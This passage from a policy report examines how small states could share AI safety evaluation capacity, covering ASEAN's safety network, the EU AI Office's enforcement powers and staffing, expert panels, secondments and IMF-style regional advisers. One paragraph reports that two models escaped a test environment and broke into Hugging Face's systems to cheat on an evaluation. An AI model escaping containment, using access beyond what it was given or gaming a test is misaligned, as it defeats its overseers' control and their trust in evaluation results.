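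ASEAN's leaders met again in Manila from 15 to 17 November 2026. Xinhua's report of the opening mentions energy, food, economic cooperation and the new digital agreement, and Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026) covers the handover of the chair to Singapore. Neither mentions the safety network. News reports are weak evidence, because a summit produces many documents and a small office can open without press coverage. But in early December it is still unclear whether the network has staff, a budget or a work plan, and Kao's deadline is less than a month away.

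The network therefore compares less well with the digital economy agreement than it once did. That treaty took about three years to negotiate and sign, and it may be in force before the secretariat is working. The declaration was quick because it postponed deciding who would pay for the secretariat, who would work there and what they would do. With a treaty, members would have had to settle these questions before signing. That would probably have taken longer overall, and some members might never have agreed, so the delay does not show that ASEAN chose the wrong form. But the delay and the slow start of the Africa AI Council both suggest that doing without a treaty saves less time than supporters hope. The digital ministers have met each January for the past two years, and their next meeting would be a natural time to approve a budget.

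### What the poorest members could get

Laos, Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste have the most to gain from a shared body but can contribute the least. Although Cambodia and Myanmar are not small states, their governments are poor and have similar trouble hiring AI specialists. Neither the Hanoi declaration nor the statement with Japan includes any provision specifically for these four countries. Japan has made the most definite offer, which covers every member state and consists mainly of training and help with language models.

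Timor-Leste's position was unclear from the start. It joined ASEAN at the same summit that adopted the declaration, and Digital Policy Alert's *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network* lists only the ten older members as implementing it. The omission is probably a matter of timing, and a voluntary network can easily admit an eleventh member. Still, it would be odd to leave Timor-Leste out, since it is the only member that is both very small and poor.

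The need for the network may grow. Astro Awani's *Indonesia gesa ASEAN bangunkan rangka kerja tadbir urus AI bersama* (2026) reports that Indonesia urged ASEAN in June 2026 to develop a framework for managing AI collectively, and that unequal access to the technology could deepen the region's existing gaps. Access to safety testing is also unequal, since developers have far more commercial reason to test a chatbot in Indonesian than in Lao.

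The network could test chatbots in these languages cheaply. It could use a standard set of 500 requests, some dangerous and some ordinary, such as a question about a child's medicine. A fluent speaker who spent five minutes on each reply would need about 42 hours, or roughly a working week, to check one chatbot in one language. Checking five popular chatbots in Khmer, Lao, Burmese and Tetum would take 20 weeks of one person's time, plus translation and an engineer to run the tests. A health ministry in Vientiane could then see whether the product it was about to buy gives safe answers in Lao.

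Some of the work would carry over between members. Malay is widely spoken in Brunei, Malaysia and Singapore and is close to Indonesian. Many Lao speakers understand Thai, so Thai evaluators could help with the first drafts of a Lao test. No other ASEAN member has a widely spoken language that close to Khmer or Burmese, so those tests would need people from Cambodia and Myanmar. This is a good reason to train evaluators from both countries.

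Training alone may do little for the weakest administrations, where officials have little chance to practise afterwards. An official from Dili could instead spend two months helping to build the Tetum test, then run it again whenever a company released a new model. Myanmar is harder to help because the army seized power there in 2021, and some partners may not want to train officials who could use what they learn to monitor or deceive the public.

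### What Singapore adds

Singapore already has a working institute and a seat in the international network. The other members would gain competent testing soonest if Singapore shared its tools and results with them, which it could do without a secretariat in Kuala Lumpur.

The secretariat would still be useful, because Singapore naturally tests what matters to Singapore. Its work on fraud by AI agents is relevant to banks across the region, but Singapore is unlikely to prioritise testing how a chatbot behaves in Khmer. Cambodia would have some influence over what gets tested if it could ask the network for a test and somebody had the job of finding the money and the Khmer speakers. Singapore has no obligation to agree, and its taxpayers may wonder why they should pay for ten other countries' evaluations. Singapore would have to contribute less if it provided the software, a partner such as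 Japan paid for the speakers, and the secretariat kept the test sets.

Singapore takes the ASEAN chair for 2027 and will have more say over the agenda. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has promised deeper integration and wider partnerships. The government also wants more businesses to use AI, with shared tools and easier movement of data across borders (Baharudin, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, 2026). Safety is not the main theme of these plans so far. Singapore took its most ambitious safety proposal, for a UN framework convention, to New York in September (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026).

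The plan for shared tools could nevertheless give the network its first real job. If small firms in eleven countries use the same AI tools on ASEAN's recommendation, one set of tests would be useful to all of them, and the governments recommending the tools would have a reason to pay for it. They could ask for results in each national language before the launch. The tools would also be a less sensitive subject than a member's elections or police.

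Singapore will hold the ASEAN chair for only a year. Malaysia used its turn to create the network, and the Philippines then concentrated on AI for small businesses. A permanent secretariat is meant to keep work going when the chair's priorities change, so the network has been most exposed to those changes while it had no secretariat. If Singapore wants the network to last beyond the next handover, staffing and funding the secretariat in 2027 would probably do more than another declaration.

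## A central office with legal powers: the European AI Office

ASEAN's network does not yet have a budget, but the European Union has had a central office for AI, the European AI Office, since 2024. It has more than 140 staff. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine those that break the rules. It works for all 27 member states, including the four smallest (Malta, Cyprus, Luxembourg and Estonia).

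### Why put the work in one office

If 27 governments each wanted ten evaluators, they would need 270 specialists, many of whom would run the same tests on the same models. A central team of 40 could test each model once and still have room for kinds of specialist that Malta might never be able to hire. It would also get more practice than a national team.

A central office can bargain on behalf of a large market. A company that disliked Malta's terms could stop selling to its fewer than 600,000 people and lose little revenue, but withdrawing from the whole EU would mean giving up a market of about 450 million. In the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*, experts counted market size and regulatory strength among Europe's sources of leverage.

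Legal power matters most when a company does not want to cooperate. Britain's institute tests models before release because developers let it, and a developer with an alarming result has the least reason to agree. An office that can compel answers does not depend on goodwill. Developers also benefit from a central office, since they deal with one authority about their models instead of 27.

### Part of the Commission

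The European Commission, the EU's executive, founded the Office with a decision in January 2024. It wanted a structure that would follow advances in AI models and play a key role in testing, investigations and enforcement (European Commission, 2024). It put the Office inside its own digital department instead of creating a separate agency, which saved time because the Commission already had premises, lawyers and a payroll. By May 2024 it had announced five units and a planned staff of 140 (Bonini, 2024, *The Office for Artificial Intelligence of the European Union is born*).

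The AI Office's budget was tight from the start. In early 2024, the Commission told diplomats that it was not counting on additional funding in the EU's 2021–27 budget, according to Euronews (2024). It planned to transfer 20 of its own staff to the Office and recruit about 80 people from elsewhere. Denmark, Finland and Sweden asked how the Commission would redistribute the money and wanted reassurance that the Office would have enough staff.

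Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the Office's budget at €46.5 million in 2025, less than half the £100 million it reported for the British institute. If the Office spent €46.5 million every year, the cost would be about 10 cents per person in the EU. Malta's share by population would be under €60,000 a year, less than one specialist's pay.

Only part of the staff works on safety. The European Commission's *European AI Office* describes six units, some of which promote AI in industry, health care and public services. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a Polish MEP that over 40 of the Office's more than 140 staff worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday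 with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a lower figure for the unit that evaluates advanced models. The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together employ 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. These two units, about half of the Office, do most of the enforcement.

### What the Office can demand

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations for general-purpose models began a year later. All developers of these models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, such as large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control.

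During the first year, the Office could not punish anyone who ignored these obligations. The Commission gained its powers to investigate, order changes and impose fines only on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

The Office can start an investigation by requesting documents and information. If these are not enough, it can require access to the model and evaluate it with its own staff or outside experts. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with sales of €20 billion, that would be €600 million, or about 13 times the budget that Transformer reported for the Office.

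The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It mainly changes the Office's role in supervising finished products, rather than the models underneath them. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the Office is now the only supervisor of most AI products, such as ChatGPT, whose maker or another company in the same group also developed the model. The Office also supervises AI that is part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

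For these products, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Office much the same powers as a competition authority. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. The Office can make a company's promises legally binding and charge a company that does not cooperate up to 5% of its average daily income for each day of delay. It can also recover its enforcement costs from companies that broke the rules, which might appeal to a poorer region.

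The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, education and public services. The rules were due in August 2026, but most will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said the delay was mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their own authorities.

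### How members share experts

The AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the Office and national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits it to 60 people, who serve renewable two-year terms. Each member state should have at least one national on the panel, provided a qualified person applies, and no more than three. All 27 states have at least one. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Jean Gové from Malta, Charalambos Menelaou from Cyprus, Michèle Finck from Luxembourg and Janika Leoste from Estonia.

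Panel members may not work for an AI provider and must publish a declaration of interests. A safety group under the Africa AI Council, where Google and Microsoft have seats, could adopt the same rules.

A national authority that wants the panel's help applies to the AI Office, explaining what it needs and why. The Office has two weeks from receiving a complete request to decide. It considers how busy the experts are and whether every member state is getting a fair chance to use them. If the Office agrees, the Commission appoints one expert to lead the task and two to contribute. The Office must give reasons for a refusal. The two-week limit doesn't cover the work itself, which is done by experts who are mostly academics with other jobs.

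Under Article 69 of the AI Act, as the Omnibus amended it, member states may have to pay the same fees for experts' help as the Commission does. Malta would pay the same rates as larger states, but only for the help it uses, and three experts for a few weeks cost far less than three permanent employees.

The panel can also act without a request. If a majority of its members believe that a model poses a systemic risk, they can send the Office a formal alert, which the Office must process within two weeks. With a full panel, an alert needs 31 votes, so an expert who notices a problem that mainly affects one small country has to persuade 30 others.

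The Act also provides for testing support structures, laboratories or similar bodies that the Commission designates to test AI and advise national authorities. Article 69 requires the Commission to coordinate their work with the panel's. A recital in the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 68*, recommends using existing resources, such as the EU's shared supercomputers and AI testing facilities. These structures seem less advanced than the panel. When the Commission described the scientific support for enforcement in August 2026, it mentioned the panel and a scientific adviser but no testing structure.

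All member states, including small ones such as Malta, sit on the AI Board. The Board coordinates national authorities, shares expertise and advises the Commission. It gives small states a say in how the Office works, though a ministry with one AI official has to spare that person for meetings.

### What Malta gets and what it still has to do

Suppose an American chatbot, running on its maker's own model, tells users in Maltese that it is human. The Act has required chatbots to identify themselves since August 2026. Malta cannot order the company to fix the problem, because only the AI Office supervises such products. Malta's market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI products on sale, has to send the Office a request naming the company, describing the facts and explaining which rule it thinks the company broke.

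The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. If it opens an investigation, it must report major developments to Malta and notify the Maltese authority before restricting the product there. Four months is a long time to wait when people use the chatbot every day. But Malta does not have to fund the investigation, and a company is much more likely to answer the Office than to answer a Maltese regulator.

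The division of work changes if a Maltese firm buys access to the same model and uses it in a tool for sorting job applications. Malta must then supervise the tool. Once the high-risk rules apply, its authority will have to check the firm's documents, look into complaints and, if necessary, take the tool off the market. The authority can ask for panel experts. If it cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the Office under the AI Act to get that information from the developer.

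National authorities also continue to supervise some products whose makers developed the model themselves. These include AI used in critical infrastructure such as water and electricity, in the courts and in regulated products, as well as systems supplied by the police, border authorities or banks. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the regulator AKOS in Slovenia, another fairly small member, confirms this. A failure in a water system could do more harm than a failure in most chatbots, so Malta still needs some technical staff or reliable access to them.

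The rules on incidents have a weakness that matters to small states. When a high-risk product under the Office's supervision causes a serious incident, the company reports it to the Office, which must promptly inform the member state where the company or its legal representative is based. For a large American company, that is often Ireland. The provision does not mention the country where the harm occurred, so the Irish authority could hear about an accident in Malta before the Maltese authority does. The Office can tell Malta as well, but a regional body elsewhere should require that the affected country be notified.

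Malta also needs a regulatory sandbox by August 2027. It can share the work by running one jointly with other members, such as Cyprus.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their authorities and tell the Commission which one would be the single contact point. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of a contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The eight are not named, so it is unclear whether Malta was among them. At least 19 countries were late, so many of them must have been larger states with far bigger civil services than Malta's.

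National authorities have to use the contact point to ask the Office to act on a product, so a country without one still has the Office working for it but has no official channel for telling it about a problem. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reminds member states that enforcement also depends on their appointing these authorities and giving them enough resources.

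### A slow start and a small team

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, the Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI developers in the EU, found the Office very cooperative before August. The new requests suggest that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

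The Office called its letters "simple" requests for information. Under the Omnibus's rules for AI products, a company may decline a simple request but can be fined for a false answer. If the Office used the term in the same sense for models, it has started with voluntary requests and can still compel answers later. That would be a sensible first step, but it would not show how well compulsion works against a developer that resists.

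The Office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers at AI companies, and firms that build products on other companies' models. More than 180 organisations have signed its code of practice on labelling AI-generated content. On 9 October 2026 the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models. The panel had first met only that summer, a year after the European Commission (2025) invited experts to apply.

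Hiring has been slow as well. *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025) reported that in May 2025 the Office still had no lead scientific adviser, despite dozens of applications. Transformer found that year that the safety unit had no head either, though it had attracted some strong researchers, including one from Britain's institute. By August 2026 the Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. A small state would struggle to recruit such people, which lends some support to a central office, even one with vacancies.

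Criticism grew in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, and urged the Office to use its powers more actively. Those powers took effect days later. They might not have prevented the incident, but they would have let the Office demand an explanation immediately.

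MEPs were already worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* describes a May 2026 debate in which they called on the Commission to act urgently. In her reply on staffing the following month, Virkkunen also cited support from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had offered access to Mythos. She added that from August developers would have to provide information and, where necessary, access to their models. Until then, the EU relied on much the same voluntary access as Britain.

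The Commission is also responding to its critics by hiring, and expects to add about 40 posts across the two enforcement units in 2027, for a total of roughly 110. The think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Nobody has enough experience of this work to know whether 110 is too few, but the critics have a reasonable case, because the British institute has more than 100 technical staff and no companies to police. The Omnibus now requires the Office to have "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process.

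Political pressure is a risk because the Office is part of the Commission, which also wants Europe to build and use more AI. Commissioners could ask the Office to go easy on a European developer, or on an American one during a trade dispute. The Omnibus shows pressure in both directions. It delayed most of the high-risk rules by 16 months, which many companies will welcome, but it also gave the Office more products to supervise and stronger powers over them. Lawfare noted that the proposed delay did not directly affect the Office's powers over general-purpose models. The Office must also publish its decisions when it finds that a product breaks the rules or accepts a company's commitments, which makes favours harder to hide. Hiding them would be harder still if the Office were a separate agency with a director whom commissioners could not easily remove.

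### What other regions could copy

The Office's strongest powers depend on EU law. The AI Act applies directly in every member state, national police may have to help if a company obstructs an inspection, and the EU's court reviews the Office's fines. ASEAN's members have no comparable agreement on AI, so an office in Kuala Lumpur could not fine a developer unless the members first agreed to a very different kind of organisation. The African Union would need similar changes.

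The Office began without additional money, so a common budget helped it less than it might seem. The Commission's large existing staff probably mattered more, because the Commission could transfer people to the Office while it recruited others, an option few regional organisations have.

The obstacle of market size varies more by region. ASEAN and the African Union both have more people than the EU, though AI companies presumably earn less from them. If their members adopted common terms, a large developer would have good reason to take them seriously. The Caribbean Community has fewer than 20 million people and would find it harder to insist on its terms.

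An expert panel needs none of these things. Fifteen small states could set one up by declaration, with a limit on members from any one country, a ban on people who work for AI companies and a deadline for answering requests. If 20 experts each gave ten days a year, that would total roughly one specialist's working year. At the £100,000 assumed earlier, each state would pay less than £7,000, plus a share of the cost of an organiser.

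The experts would have no legal right to information from developers, but governments could obtain some of it as customers. A health ministry buying a patient helpline could use the contract to require the supplier to answer the panel's questions and let the panel test the product before launch. A supplier that refused to answer would lose the sale. Such contracts would not cover chatbots that people download themselves, but they would cover the products for which a government is most directly responsible.

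## Lending and sharing experts instead of building a new body

A panel of experts can tell a health ministry what to ask a supplier, but somebody in the ministry still has to understand the answers. Many small states have nobody who can, which is the main argument for sharing specialists across a region before founding a new institution. Three evaluators with laptops and an account with the developer could start testing a model within a week in a borrowed room, while a new office could not test one until it had evaluators.

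The record of new bodies partly supports this argument. More than a year after ASEAN's leaders created their network, it is unclear whether it has any staff, and the European AI Office got started partly because the Commission could transfer staff to it. A secondment needs only an agreement between two employers, without the need to choose a host state, and either employer can end it if it goes badly. People who work together also pass on skills that are hard to write down.

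Lending experts does not create more of them. If Barbados lends its only evaluator to Grenada, the Caribbean has no more evaluators than before. The region gains only if the expert does more useful work in the host country than at home, trains someone there, or comes from a place with specialists to spare. For most small states, that place will be a large institute or a university, often outside the region.

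### Who pays, who directs and who keeps the expert

| Arrangement | Who usually pays | Who directs the work | Where the person ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ministry lends an official to a regional body | The ministry, sometimes with an allowance from the body | The regional body | Back in the ministry |
| A large institute lends an evaluator to a small state | The institute or an aid budget | The small state's ministry, day to day | Back at the institute |
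| Several states share a resident adviser | Donors, with contributions from the states | A regional centre, following priorities the states help to set | In another post, often abroad |
| Several states keep a roster of experts on call | Whoever asks for the work, or a common fund | The government that asked | In the same job as before |

The last column matters a great deal to a small state. An official who works at a regional body brings what she learned home with her. A visiting evaluator leaves little of his knowledge behind unless local officials have worked beside him. With a shared adviser or a roster, no ministry has to give anyone up, but none gains a permanent employee.

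Governments and donors can also split the cost. The ODI Fellowship, which a London think tank started in 1963, sent young economists to work in ministries for two years. The host government paid roughly a local salary and the scheme topped it up. A ministry that pays part of the salary has some reason to turn down a fellow it does not need, and a better claim to direct one it accepts. The Commonwealth Fund for Technical Cooperation, set up in 1971, pools voluntary contributions from member governments and provides experts to members that ask for them.

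### Europe's seconded officials

European governments lend many experts to the European Commission. EFTA, the association of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland, puts the number at about 1,000. They come from all 27 EU member states, the EFTA countries and elsewhere, and remain employed by the organisations that sent them. According to the Commission's *Rules on the secondment to the Commission of national experts* (2008), the scheme is meant to give the Commission expertise it cannot easily find in-house and to give national officials experience of European policy.

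EU agencies have similar schemes. Their secondments usually last 6 to 24 months, and the home employer pays the salary, according to the EU Agencies Network's *Agencies/JUs cooperate with national institutions to enhance cooperation with Member States*. The European Commission may add an allowance, as in its *Vacancy Notice for a Post of Seconded National Expert* (2026), which offers 24 months in Brussels from the end of this year. If a specialist costs £100,000 a year, as assumed earlier, a ministry would spend £200,000 on such a posting and go without the specialist for two years.

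The rules of the Council of the European Union (2015), where member governments meet, also let its secretariat accept experts from non-profit universities and research organisations, case by case. A small region would do well to copy this, because its best AI specialist may well work at a university. The rules also allow secondments at no cost to the secretariat, which would suit a regional body with no budget, but the lender would have to pay the full cost.

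The size of the Commission's scheme shows that governments think lending experts is worthwhile. It is weaker evidence that lending suits very small administrations, because a large ministry can spare a lawyer more easily. The experts have jobs to return to, but they may not return, and their ministries may not use what they learned.

### Resident advisers in the Caribbean and the Pacific

For decades, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has based specialists in a region to work for several governments. Its Pacific centre, PFTAC, opened in Fiji in 1993, and its Caribbean centre, CARTAC, opened in Barbados in 2001. By August 2025 the IMF had 17 regional centres, according to its *Regional Capacity Development Centers* (2025). The Pacific and Caribbean centres help with taxes, budgets, bank supervision and economic statistics, fields that small administrations also find hard to staff.

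A steering committee of member governments, donors and the IMF agrees on multi-year priorities, and the IMF runs the centre day to day. When a government wants help with, say, its customs service, a resident adviser works with customs officials and brings in short-term consultants for particular jobs. Specialists at IMF headquarters check the quality of the advice.

PFTAC had seven resident advisers in its fifth phase, from July 2017 to April 2023, according to Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT. They delivered about 30% of the training and advice, and short-term consultants delivered the rest. The budget was $39.7 million, or about $6.8 million a year, which is about $425,000 a year for each of the 16 members. The members contributed 10% of the budget, an average of about $43,000 each a year. New Zealand, Australia and the European Union were the largest donors.

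CARTAC uses a similar model, with 12 specialists serving 23 countries and territories, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Project profile — Caribbean Regional Technical Assistance Center*. Other organisations can also lend it staff. The Caribbean Development Bank approved up to $300,000 to post one of its economists there for three years, and later up to $375,000 to fund an economist for another three. That was $100,000 to $125,000 a year in the early 2000s, and an AI engineer today would cost considerably more.

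*Independent Evaluation of the Pacific Financial Technical Assistance Center* (Murray, Abrams and Vaai, 2009) rated the centre "Good" overall, the second-highest of four grades. The work of its four resident advisers at the time scored higher than any other form of help. But the evaluation rated the sustainability of the benefits only "Modest", one grade lower. Governments with limited capacity sometimes needed several years and considerable help from other donors to act on a recommendation.

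In 2021 another evaluation found that PFTAC's projects had reached 55% of their planned milestones on average, partly because governments repeatedly had to deal with other matters. The people consulted still thought the centre was excellent value for money. In the Caribbean, Global Affairs Canada reported that by June 2023 CARTAC's projects had entirely or largely achieved half of their 737 intended outcomes and partly achieved another 37%. A region that shared AI advisers in this way should therefore expect useful work, but perhaps only half of what was planned.

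*The Capacity Development Work of the IMF in Small Developing States* (de Las Casas and Balasubramanian, 2022), from the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, covered 34 countries with populations under 1.5 million. Officials there strongly preferred resident experts and longer engagements to one-off visits. Internal IMF research also found that governments put more advice into practice when resident advisers, short-term experts on the ground or a regional centre were involved. That fits what the officials said, but it is only a correlation, and the IMF may send more people to governments that are already keen to act.

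These centres are themselves institutions, with premises, committees and support from a headquarters in Washington. They are good evidence for sharing experts, but weaker evidence that a region can do so without building a new body. Advisers on AI would also need somebody to check their work, which Singapore's institute could do for Southeast Asia and Britain's might do for the Caribbean.

### What remains when the adviser leaves

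Advisers can help a government set up an office with its own staff and routines, which can keep working after the advisers leave. The IMF credits CARTAC with helping Guyana's revenue authority set up a division for large taxpayers, which helped to raise tax revenue by $210 million, or 4% of GDP. The example comes from a promotional brochure, so it is presumably one of the best. An adviser on AI could try to set up an incident desk with a standard form and an official who answers the telephone.

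The danger is capacity substitution, in which outside experts do a government's work without making it better able to do that work itself. De Las Casas and Balasubramanian call this "capacity supplementation" and describe advisers who end up helping to run national agencies day to day. The Pacific Financial Technical Assistance Centre told Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade that in the Pacific the problem was mainly in national statistics offices, especially those of small and fragile states.

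This could happen with AI. Suppose a minister wants to know by Friday whether schools may use a certain chatbot. The adviser can test it alone by then, or spend two weeks showing an official how to do it. Testing it alone will often be the right choice, but if the adviser does that every time, the official will never learn.

IMF staff suggested two safeguards, clear terms of reference and a limit of around four years on an adviser's stay. These would help, but they conflict with what makes resident advisers useful. The advisers know the officials, understand how the ministry works and follow up on their own advice, all of which takes time. A useful check would be to have an official rerun last year's test on a new model once a year without the adviser present, so that the ministry finds out before the adviser's contract ends if the official cannot do it.

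For the smallest countries, it may be right for outside experts to fill some posts permanently. Tuvalu has around 10,000 people and cannot realistically keep its own specialist in biological risks. The 2021 evaluation recommended long-term solutions for Pacific states that need this kind of support, and DFAT partly agreed, though it doubted that governments and donors could work them out quickly during the pandemic. A state that will need outside experts indefinitely should budget for them on that basis, because a five-year grant meant to end in self-sufficiency will leave the post vacant when the money runs out.

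More of the experts could come from the region itself. Murray and colleagues urged PFTAC in 2009 to make more use of Pacific expertise, and evaluators made a similar recommendation in 2021. They suggested taking promising officials from member governments on missions to other countries, so that they could later work as consultants. For example, a Samoan official might help test a Tongan chatbot and then run the next test in Samoa. But similar recommendations 12 years apart suggest that centres do not find this easy.

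Governments can also receive more help than they can use. The IMF spent an average of about $700,000 a year on advice and training for each small developing state, and some of its staff thought this was too much in certain cases. They also told de Las Casas and Balasubramanian that some governments accepted free help for the sake of appearances, or asked for it to delay a difficult reform. Some staff suggested that countries should pay part of the cost. Projects in small developing states had an average implementation score of 2.39, compared with 2.48 in low-income developing countries and 2.65 in advanced economies. These modest gaps are consistent with small administrations having trouble absorbing advice.

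### What the AI institutes have agreed

AI safety institutes have started to plan staff exchanges, mostly with one another. The British and American governments included personnel exchanges in their partnership, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site. In May 2024 Carter reported for the news site DIGIT that a partnership between Britain and Canada would enable secondments. A later agreement between Britain and Australia is meant to "open the door to staff exchanges", according to ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks*. All four countries already have institutes, and an agreement that allows exchanges does not mean that any staff have moved.

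*AI Safety Institutes* also suggests secondments for developing countries, which can rarely match the salaries that AI companies pay. Courses are easier to arrange than secondments. The London School of Economics says it taught one on AI governance in March 2026 for policymakers from across Latin America, with lectures and workshops on each country's experience. Such a course can help officials ask better questions, but it does not provide their ministry with an evaluator.

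Small states could also get experts through a fellowship like the Horizon Fellowship in the United States, which has used philanthropic money to place AI specialists in federal agencies and congressional offices. A version for small states could copy the ODI's split salary, and bar fellows from working for AI companies at the same time, as the EU does with its expert panel. The fellows would probably be young and would not know the country well. They would be most useful where at least one local official could work with them.

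The British institute could spare a few people, since lending two would take less than 2% of its technical staff. In return it would learn how products fail in languages and public services that it would otherwise rarely see. Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle than staffing. Evaluators who have tested unreleased models know things that companies and security agencies want kept secret. They could not share that information with a host ministry, but a ministry choosing a patient helpline would have little need for it.

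The host would also depend on a foreign government. *Safer together*, another article on the OECD site, recommends personnel exchanges and allows each institute to specialise, but warns that a political shift or diplomatic dispute could end the cooperation. A large institute could cope with losing a partner, but a small state whose only evaluator is on loan from London could lose all its testing capacity in a dispute over tax havens. Two advisers from different countries, or one employed by a regional university, would be safer.

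### When a ministry has only two specialists

The main objection to lending is that small states have the fewest experts to spare. A ministry with two AI specialists loses half its capacity when it lends one, and perhaps all its expertise in a subject. Reimbursing the salary does not help much, since the ministry was already short of people. Even ordinary cooperation takes up staff time, as CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* points out about the institutes' own network.

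The ministry may also lose the official for good. Two years at a large institute would make her far more attractive to a company in London or Singapore. De Las Casas and Balasubramanian found that brain drain and reliance on single individuals made it harder for small states to keep skills and act on advice. The IMF's help was mostly with public finance, and someone who can test AI models is presumably more likely to be hired away.

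Evidence from SCFMC (2020), a centre that trains finance officials from small countries, is more encouraging. Its evaluation, which covered the decade to 2019 and included nine country studies, found that little of the benefit had been lost to staff turnover or migration. Officials who changed jobs might use their technical skills less, but they kept using their management skills. The finding may not carry over well to AI, because an official who moves from the finance ministry to the central bank still works for the country, while an AI specialist who joins a foreign company probably does not.

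I would not expect any single remedy to solve both problems.

Backfilling means paying for a replacement while the specialist is away. It works well for an accountant, who may be easy to replace. In a country with two AI specialists, there may be no third to hire, however large the grant. It would be better for a large institute to send an evaluator to the ministry and take the ministry's official for the same period. The ministry would have two specialists throughout, though the visitor will need a few weeks to learn how things work.

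Return clauses require officials to come back for a set time or repay the cost of their training. They can discourage people from leaving for a slightly better salary, but an AI company that wants somebody badly enough can cover a £40,000 repayment with a signing bonus. A clause strict enough to stop this might also discourage good people from applying. A promotion and a job that uses their new skills would probably do more to bring officials back.

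Part-time and remote work avoid much of the loss. An official who gives two days a week to a regional test from her own desk is still available to her ministry for the other three. The IMF's remote help during the pandemic gave more flexibility and made distance matter less, but staff told de Las Casas and Balasubramanian that it made advice much harder to absorb, especially in small states, and some countries had poor connections. The 2021 evaluation of PFTAC was more positive about remote work and recommended combining it with visits. This mixture should suit AI testing better than tax reform, because evaluators often access the model over the internet anyway. They still need to visit the clinic or school to find out how people use it.

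Better handovers protect the states that share an adviser. The PFTAC evaluators wanted the centre to choose replacements well in advance and have the old and new advisers overlap for at least two months, which would add about 4% to the cost of a four-year post. According to DFAT, PFTAC agreed to longer handovers and to avoid replacing both advisers in the same programme at once. These measures are a sensible response to a known problem, but PFTAC was still planning them, so that evaluation does not prove that they work. It also makes sense to give several officials basic training before sending one away for in-depth training, so that the others can keep the work going.

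The objection is therefore strongest against full-time loans from the smallest ministries, where I think it is decisive unless the ministry receives someone in return. It is much weaker when a large institute lends the expert, or when several states share an adviser whom none of them had to give up.

### Keeping experts on call

A roster is the cheapest way to share people, since governments pay only for the days they use. Murray and colleagues recommended in 2009 that PFTAC use more short-term experts, and by PFTAC's fifth phase they did most of the work. The IMF vetted each expert before a posting. Resident advisers normally recruited and supervised them, so someone who knew the country could explain the job and check the result.

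A small state using a roster on its own would have to do all that itself. An official who cannot tell whether a helpline's wrong answers come from the model or from the clinic's own database may call the wrong expert. Everyone on the roster may also be busy when a widely used model fails in several countries at once. The EU's panel has a deadline for deciding whether to provide experts, but a region that wanted help in emergencies would need to pay a few people to stay on call.

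Resident advisers and a roster work better together. Suppose eight small states shared two advisers at £200,000 a year each, including travel, and bought 100 days of other experts' time at £1,000 a day. This would cost £500,000, or £62,500 per state, which is less than one specialist's pay. If donors covered 90%, roughly as they did for PFTAC, each state would pay £6,250. But some IMF staff said governments asked for whatever help they knew had donor funding. The states might do better to pay a larger share and choose the work themselves.

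Two advisers could test a few chatbots each year, help ministries write contracts and teach an official in each country to handle incident reports. They could not test a frontier model for every serious danger, so they would have to use what the large institutes publish. They would need an employer, a desk and somebody to arrange their successors. A regional university could provide these without a treaty, and could keep the test sets when the advisers moved on.

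## The case against regional bodies: national, bilateral and global alternatives

Two advisers shared by eight states would still rely on large institutes for the hardest tests, and on each government to act on the results. A sceptic could conclude that a regional body adds little. Small states could instead hire a few people of their own, attach themselves to an institute such as Britain's, or press for a global arrangement.

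### A small unit in each government

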